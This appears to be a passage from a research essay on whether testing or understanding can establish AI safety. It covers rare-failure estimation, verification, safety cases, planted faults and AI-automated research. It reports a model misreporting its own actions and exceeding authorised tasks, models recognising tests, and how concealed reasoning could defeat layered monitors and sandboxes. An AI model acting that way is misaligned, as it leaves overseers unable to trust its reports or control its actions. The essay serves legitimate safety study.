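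Test results also led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back with people.

According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had at the same time become better at completing complex tasks. A benchmark that counted only completed tasks would have favoured it. OpenAI did not yet know what had caused the problem when it decided not to release the model, and planned to investigate afterwards. It could make that decision without a theory or even a known mechanism.

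The case is good evidence that tests can find common faults, but it provides little evidence about rare ones. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original report did not name, so outsiders cannot tell how often it misbehaved. The same tests would probably have missed a fault that occurred once in a million tasks.

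When a model can recognise tests, a failed test is usually more informative than a passed one, because it at least shows that the model can behave badly. But Li and colleagues point out that a model might behave badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences.

### Trust in a design

People trust most machines partly because someone can explain how they work. Alex Flint's 2020 essay *Search versus design* is about this kind of trust. An engineer who designs a car divides it into parts and gives each part a short, accurate description, so others can use it without knowing every detail. Flint calls each part with its description an "abstraction layer". Anyone who doubts a description can look at the smaller parts underneath. He describes training a neural network as a form of search, in which a computer tries many candidates and keeps those that score best.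 The trained network has no such layers because search does not need them.

His example is a program that sorts lists of whole numbers, in a setting where one mistake would kill people. This is an ideal problem for machine learning, since a computer can produce unlimited examples with correct answers. But even if a network passes every test, the tests included a longest list and a largest number, and nobody knows what the network will do beyond them. A programmer who writes a sorting program, however, can explain why each step works for a list of any length.

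Flint concludes that testing alone is enough only for simple things. He points out that American aviation regulators approve a new aircraft based on both flight tests and a description of how each subsystem works. The earlier calculation shows why they need the description, since no manufacturer could test for a billion hours.

London's examples are a problem for this conclusion, because the effects of a drug on the human body are complex. Flint could answer that doctors use drugs in bodies much like those in the trial, and accept rates of harm that nobody would accept from an airliner. A design's description can also be wrong. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX relied on mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond when an automatic system pushed the nose down, and 346 people died in two crashes. Investigators could find the mistake because the reasoning was written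 down, but they found it after the crashes.

In a related post, *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Flint imagines a world that has machine learning but not Newton's laws. People train a network that accurately predicts the positions of the planets, then train it to explain its predictions. They can check the predictions against the sky, but they can judge the explanations only by how plausible they seem. The training would therefore reward plausible explanations whether or not they were true, so Flint thinks people have to look inside the network.

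Christiano, who founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center, replied that design had done well in other fields but that search was badly outperforming it in AI. He was hopeful mainly because AI systems might one day do the designing. Another commenter argued that a problem would remain even then. Someone could understand every part of a hand-designed system at the start, but once the system had learned from a book, it would contain knowledge that nobody had put there. Design would make the learning procedure understandable, but not necessarily what the system learned.

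Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the same comparison as Rahimi but reach a much more alarming conclusion. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they describe AI developers as alchemists who grow systems they do not understand. Ordinary engineers learn from failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers could not do this with an AI capable of overpowering humanity, because people would not survive the failure. Developers can test only systems that are too weak to overpower humanity or have no opportunity to, so the tests take place under different conditions from those in which a mistake would be fatal.

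This is an argument about distribution shift in a case where even one failure would be unacceptable. It is sound if the shift is large and developers have no other evidence about what lies beyond it. If abilities grow gradually, each model gives some information about the next, and people can correct faults while they are still small. But the results on evaluation awareness suggest that the usual tests could become less informative as models improve. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also depends on their claim that such an AI would act against people. They argue for that claim separately, and the limits of testing neither prove nor disprove it.

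### Proofs about systems that people cannot read

Some researchers hope to prove that a system is safe without understanding how it works inside. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a plan that requires a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world model is right.

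Suppose a neural network controls the flow into a water tank 10 metres high. According to the world model, the level rises by at most 0.2 metres a minute and the inlet valve takes at most three minutes to close. A simple program monitors the level and closes the valve at 9 metres, whatever the network does. The level can then reach at most 9 + 3 × 0.2 = 9.6 metres, which proves that the tank will not overflow. Nobody has to understand the network, since the proof depends only on the world model and the simple program. But if rust makes the valve take six minutes to close, the level could reach 10.2 metres and the tank could overflow, even though the proof follows correctly from the world model.

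Critics focus on this difference. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to a model of the world, not to the world, and that nobody has models of people, biology or society accurate enough for strong guarantees. A water tank is easy to describe, but nobody knows how to write a formula for some of the harms an assistant can cause when it answers questions about medicine or politics.

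Defenders can answer that a world model does not have to be exact. It can include a range of possibilities, such as a valve that takes between one and ten minutes to operate, and the proof can put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out. This is a good reply for machines with a narrow job, but for a general assistant, someone still has to specify what counts as harm, which is the hardest part.

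Proving things about the network itself is possible but difficult. For example, a tiny network might have an input x between 0.4 and 0.6, two internal units, a = max(0, 2x − 1) and b = max(0, 1 − 2x), and an output of a + b. Its specification might require an output below 0.3. A quick check shows that a and b are each at most 0.2, so the output is at most 0.4. That limit is too high to prove the requirement, even though the requirement is true. But a is zero when x is below 0.5, and b is zero when x is above 0.5, so checking the two halves separately shows that the output never exceeds 0.2.

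Each additional unit can double the number of pieces to check. With 300 units there could be 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues avoided checking most of them and proved several properties of networks that size from a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so almost certainly no method is fast for every network. Later tools can handle some networks with millions of parameters, but usually only for narrow properties like the earlier one about photograph labels.

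In 2026, proofs about large language models are still far out of reach, because the models are thousands of times larger than the networks verified so far and there is no agreed formula for a property like honesty. People might be able to prove more about a network if they understood it better. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) proved minimum levels of accuracy for small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. They could have done this by checking every possible input, but to write shorter proofs they had to use what they knew about the mechanism inside the network. This is a good argument for studying mechanisms, although the task was extremely simple.

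### Estimating failures that no test would find

People may also be able to estimate the rate of a rare failure without proving anything. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tried to estimate how often a model would produce a particular output that was too rare to appear in a reasonable number of random trials.

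Researchers can estimate the rate of a rare failure by importance sampling, in which they deliberately produce risky inputs and then correct for how rare those inputs are in real use. Suppose that a model fails only when two particular words appear together, and that each word independently appears in one input in 10,000. The failure rate is then one in 100 million, and a million random trials would probably miss it. The researchers instead make each word appear independently in half the inputs, so a quarter of the trials fail. Each word is now 5,000 times as common as in real use, so they count each failure as 1/5,000² of a failure. A quarter of 1/5,000² is one in 100 million, the true rate, and a few hundred trials are enough to estimate it.

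The researchers have to know which words to add, or have a search procedure that finds them. If the search never finds a dangerous input, they will estimate a failure rate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried to extrapolate from the model's internal numbers on ordinary inputs, which doesn't require observing any failures. If a failure occurs when some internal quantity is at least six standard deviations above its average, and the quantity follows a normal distribution, the failure rate is about one in a billion. The estimate could be badly wrong, however, if extreme values are more common than the normal distribution implies.

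In tests on small transformers, both approaches did better than random trials, and importance sampling did best. That is somewhat disappointing given the research's aim, since the failures people most need to estimate are those no search can find. The method also needs an exact description of the inputs, which nobody has for what real users type into a chatbot. Still, this work addresses the weakness in the rule of three more directly than any benchmark does, and it treats understanding as a way to get better estimates.

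### Arguments that combine both kinds of evidence

Engineers in dangerous industries usually rely on both tests and reasons. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument starts from a claim, such as that a reactor will not release dangerous radiation, and divides it into smaller claims until evidence supports each one. The evidence may be a test, a calculation, a proof or experience with similar machines. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that developers of the most capable AI models also use safety cases and be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

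OpenAI adopted the idea after several incidents in which its models acted outside the limits set for them. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

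The guidelines are meant to protect the evidence as well as collect it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether a model recognises tests and set thresholds that block the training run. They should also keep the model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from the automatic graders. If the graders could see it, they might reward reasoning that looks harmless, and people could then learn less from it. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each safety case, and any of them should be able to veto the run. The guidelines do not cover deployment.

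By November 2026, safety cases had become part of OpenAI's process. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes layers of protection that include training for good behaviour, monitoring, and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach). If each of three layers misses one dangerous action in ten, and their mistakes are independent, only one in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all miss the same actions, one in ten does. A model that could recognise tests, conceal its reasoning and find weaknesses in a sandbox might cause all the layers to fail together. A safety case therefore needs a reason to believe that the layers fail independently, and testing each layer separately cannot provide one.

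A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it already assumed the aircraft was safe. AI developers have a motive to assume their models are safe, since they want to release them.

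Outside checks reduce this risk. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four independent organisations examine its models and safeguards. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training rewarded models for working secretly against their developers, whether strong tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether people could detect the reasoning behind it. These questions need different kinds of evidence, only some of which comes from tests. In the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will not have the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. OpenAI can also ask for confidential information to be redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

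It is still unclear how much evidence developers should need. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a proposal by OpenAI's leaders that developers should show that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set level of ability. The leaders would measure ability partly by how well a model predicts text, and at the lowest level they would look mainly at whether people can monitor the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that text-prediction scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits.

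### Planting faults in models

Researchers could compare testing with understanding by hiding known faults in models. A developer would train 40 similar models and plant a fault in half of them, triggered by conditions that occur at a known rate, such as once in a million ordinary requests. One group of assessors could only run the models. The other group, with the same computing budget, could also examine the parameters and training records. Both groups would state the highest failure rate they could not rule out for each model, and referees would compare these limits with the true rates.

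If the first group's limits were as low as the second group's and held about as often, developers could reasonably rely on testing and spend less on explanations. If models with clean test records often contained faults that only the second group found, a clean record would not be enough where one failure in a million matters. The developer would have to plant several kinds of fault, including some that disappear when the input looks like a test, because a single kind might suit one group's methods.

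Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so before each release developers should also publish the failure rates they expect, then compare them with the rates in use. A popular model could provide three million real cases within a day. Someone would soon notice a wrong postcode, but people would first need a way to find out that a model's report on its own work was false.

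## Whether automated research will favour experiment or theory

AI systems now do part of the research that produces new AI systems, which changes the cost of both experiment and theory. An agent, here a language model that writes and runs code by itself, can set up a trial, monitor it and read the results for much less than a researcher's salary. A laboratory with thousands of agents can try far more changes than its staff could, so it has less need for theory to narrow the choices. But each training run still takes as much computation as before. If reasoning becomes cheap while processors stay scarce, laboratories will want to learn more from each run, and theory can help them do that.

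Agents cut the cost of small trials by a larger proportion than that of large ones. Suppose a small trial takes $10 of computation and two hours of a researcher's time at $100 an hour. If an agent does the researcher's part for $5, the cost falls from $210 to $15. A large trial might take $1 million of computation and $20,000 of researchers' time, so even free labour would make it only 2% cheaper. Agents therefore strengthen the earlier argument from cheap trials where trials are small, but barely affect it where they are large.

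### A hundredfold increase in research labour

Economists use a simple formula for work that needs two inputs. With equal weights, it is

R = (½Cʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research output, C is the computing power available for experiments, and L is research labour, whether from people or agents. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of either holds back the work. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other.

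Suppose computing power C and labour L both start at 1, and L grows to 100 while C stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and output is 2/(1 + 0.01), or about 1.98. If σ is 2, r is ½ and output is (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30.

| Research labour | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

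The formula can also measure the value of theory. A theory that lets a laboratory learn as much from half the computation has the same effect as doubling C.

| Research labour | Gain from the theory if σ = 0.5 | Gain from the theory if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 46% |
| 100 | 98% | 8% |

Cheap agents roughly triple the percentage gain from a theory that halves the computation if labour and computing power are complements, and remove most of that gain if they are substitutes. The same is true of anything else that halves the computation, such as a reliable scaling law or a better choice of experiments. Theory would therefore have to compete with those methods even if labour and computing power are complements.

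### What the published estimates are worth

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by using much more of it per employee, computing power and labour are probably substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58. In the formula above, a hundredfold increase in labour would then multiply output by about 35.

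But the models were growing too, so an experiment close to full size needed more and more computation. When Whitfill and Wu counted the number of such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw computing power, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments.

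The data do not show which of these estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research computing only for OpenAI in one year, when it reportedly spent a third as much on research computing as on training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took 10%. The definitions differ. A wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong because it in effect assumes that the number of full-sized experiments never changed. The later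 paper, which they co-wrote, calls their findings inconclusive.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, theory would matter by letting companies extrapolate from smaller experiments. If a company can extrapolate accurately from experiments a thousandth of the full size, it can run 1,000 of them with the computing power needed for one full-sized run. Whitfill and Wu treat the ratio between the two sizes as fixed, but the rule for carrying learning rates from narrow networks to wide ones increases it, and so does a better scaling law. If agents found more such methods, a shortage of processors would matter less, even if labour cannot replace experiments directly.

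*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. These numbers come from models of economic growth and describe how far research tasks can replace each other, so they are not another measurement of the same thing. The computing power in the model runs the AI researchers themselves, and Tadepalli states that the model leaves out the computation that experiments need. In 49% of the simulations, AI progress kept accelerating with no additional people or processors. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the inputs are so uncertain.

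As the paper notes, agents also need processors, so an hour of an agent's reasoning uses computing power that could have gone into an experiment. Plentiful reasoning by agents favours theory only if deriving a result takes less computation than the experiments it replaces, and neither paper models the choice between the two.

### Autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a small project called autoresearch in March 2026. According to Garry's List, it has three main files. One is fixed, one contains instructions that a person writes in ordinary language, and the third contains about 630 lines of code for training a small language model, which an AI agent edits. The agent changes the code, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improves, discards it otherwise, and starts again. It can run about 12 experiments an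 hour, or about 100 in a night, on a single graphics processor.

Giving every version of the model the same five minutes makes runs comparable even if the agent changes the model's size. It also limits what the agent can discover, because the best model for five minutes on one processor may not be the best on a faster one, or for a run that lasts a month.

*Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that agents made 110 changes to Karpathy's code in 12 hours and lowered the loss on new text without slowing training. Karpathy later described a run in which an agent tried about 700 changes over about two days and found about 20 that helped. Together, those 20 or so changes cut the training time of a larger model from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.

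The improvement in the larger model is the most important part of the result. Keeping whatever scores best also keeps lucky changes, like the useless variants described earlier. Lucky changes would probably not have helped a different model, so at least some of these were real improvements. An 11% saving is useful, but the agent was adjusting a design that people had already chosen, and it did not have to explain why any change worked.

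Karpathy expects many agents to work in parallel, like a community of researchers. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that agents can improve any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", or that has a more efficient substitute, such as the result of training a smaller network. More agents will not supply a good measure where researchers lack one. Nielsen's argument for trials that need few resources also depended on a measure that is efficient to evaluate, as does AlphaEvolve.

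AI agents may pull research towards questions whose answers are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues expect agents to help more with speeding up finished models than with designing architectures, because a faster program is easier to check. Such gains can run out. If a program already uses half of a processor's capacity, further search can't make it more than twice as fast on that processor.

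### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. The number of experiments per experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025.

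These figures show that people use agents heavily, but not how much faster research goes. The company's supply of processors also grew, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning, and people still decided which results to pursue.

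In August, new security rules restricted work on OpenAI's strongest models, and within a week the number of processors assigned to them for reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. Researchers used most of the freed processors for other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. They evidently had more experiments waiting than they could run. This is what one would expect if processors, rather than labour, were limiting the research, but a single week at one company is thin evidence.

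Anthropic published its own measure, the R&D Automation Index, later that month. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL4 the AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August, Claude had reached AL4 in 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached AL5 in any of it.

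To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 378 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated it was, so Claude was judging work that Claude had done. Tadepalli adds that Anthropic weighted the categories by staff time and published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings or see which tasks people still do.

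Those remaining tasks may soon matter most. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the slowest step at Anthropic, and that the company compared this to Amdahl's law, under which the unimproved part of a task limits the overall speed-up.

### Research questions with and without a score

Anthropic has also tested agents on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. The agents had to train a strong model on a weaker model's answers and recover as much as possible of the performance lost by using the weaker teacher. According to The Next Web, they recovered 97% of this loss, compared with 23% for two human researchers. This task goes well beyond tuning a learning rate. But a computer could calculate the score, so the agents could try an idea, check the result and try another. Two researchers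 are also a small comparison group.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research that is harder to score. They gave agents the central questions of two good papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation for each question. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote.

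Two papers are too few to establish what agents cannot do, and authors may be too harsh on answers that approach their question differently. Still, agents did very well in the alignment experiment, where they had a score to measure their progress, and badly on the questions from the two papers, where they had to decide what would count as an answer. For now this favours experiment, since theorists do a lot of the kind of work the agents found difficult.

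### Theory produced by AI

Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can check a proof written in a suitable formal language. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not made public. Many come with proofs in Lean, one of these languages, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. The results in the manuscripts without Lean proofs remain unverified until mathematicians check them.

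If models can prove theorems in number theory and geometry, they can probably prove some about neural networks. A formal check would have caught the mistakes in the original convergence proofs for Adam and AMSGrad, though practitioners would have learned little about language models from a correct proof. Experiments would still be needed to test whether real networks satisfy a proof's assumptions, as they were for the rule for transferring learning rates.

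Neural networks suit such measurements because, as Simon and colleagues stress, whoever trains a network can observe everything about the process. Agents could propose a thousand formulas for how the loss will fall and discard those that fail on small runs. Theorists would then be working by trial and error too, and they would have to test the surviving formulas on new runs, since some of the thousand would fit the earlier runs by luck.

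Some people object that human theorists are wasting their time because AI systems will understand learning before people do. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, while Simon and colleagues expect their ten open questions to take up to a decade. If OpenAI meets its target, AI systems might answer many of those questions before human theorists do.

This objection concerns who will find the theory and gives no reason to doubt that one exists. Anyone who expects AI to discover it has in effect accepted Simon and colleagues' main claim. The objection weakens the case for paying people to look for the theory now, but only to the extent that one trusts the forecast that AI will find it.

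The aims Simon and colleagues set for their theory also suggest a reply. They want it to be intuitive, meaning simple enough to take the mystery out of deep learning, and to help people regulate powerful models. If an AI system produced a formula that people couldn't understand, it might save a company a lot of computation without helping a regulator. People would need enough theory of their own to judge the formula, especially if it concerned the safety of the system that produced it.

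### Varying labour and computation

Cunningham and colleagues suggest several ways to measure how far research labour can replace experiments. A company could randomly assign its teams different amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. Running the same trial with AI agents instead of people would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

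The survey would probably reveal little. In the formula above, doubling labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could estimate their progress that precisely. Increasing labour a hundredfold would separate the two cases much better, since output would double if σ is 0.5 and grow thirtyfold if it is 2. A company could test this by assigning 100 times as many agents, though it could not hire 100 times as many researchers.

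The same experiment could compare theory with trial and error. Teams of one, ten and 100 agents would try to improve the training of a model much larger than any they could test. Every team would have the same computing budget for experiments, and the organisers would separately record how much computing the agents used for reasoning. Half the teams could search however they liked, while the others would have to derive a prediction before each experiment and use the experiment to test it.

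If the lead of the teams that made predictions grew with the number of agents, plentiful reasoning would be making theory more valuable. If the other teams kept up simply by choosing and reading their experiments better, laboratories could continue without theory. Because agents may already have read the answers to old questions, the organisers should use new ones each time, including some with no obvious score.
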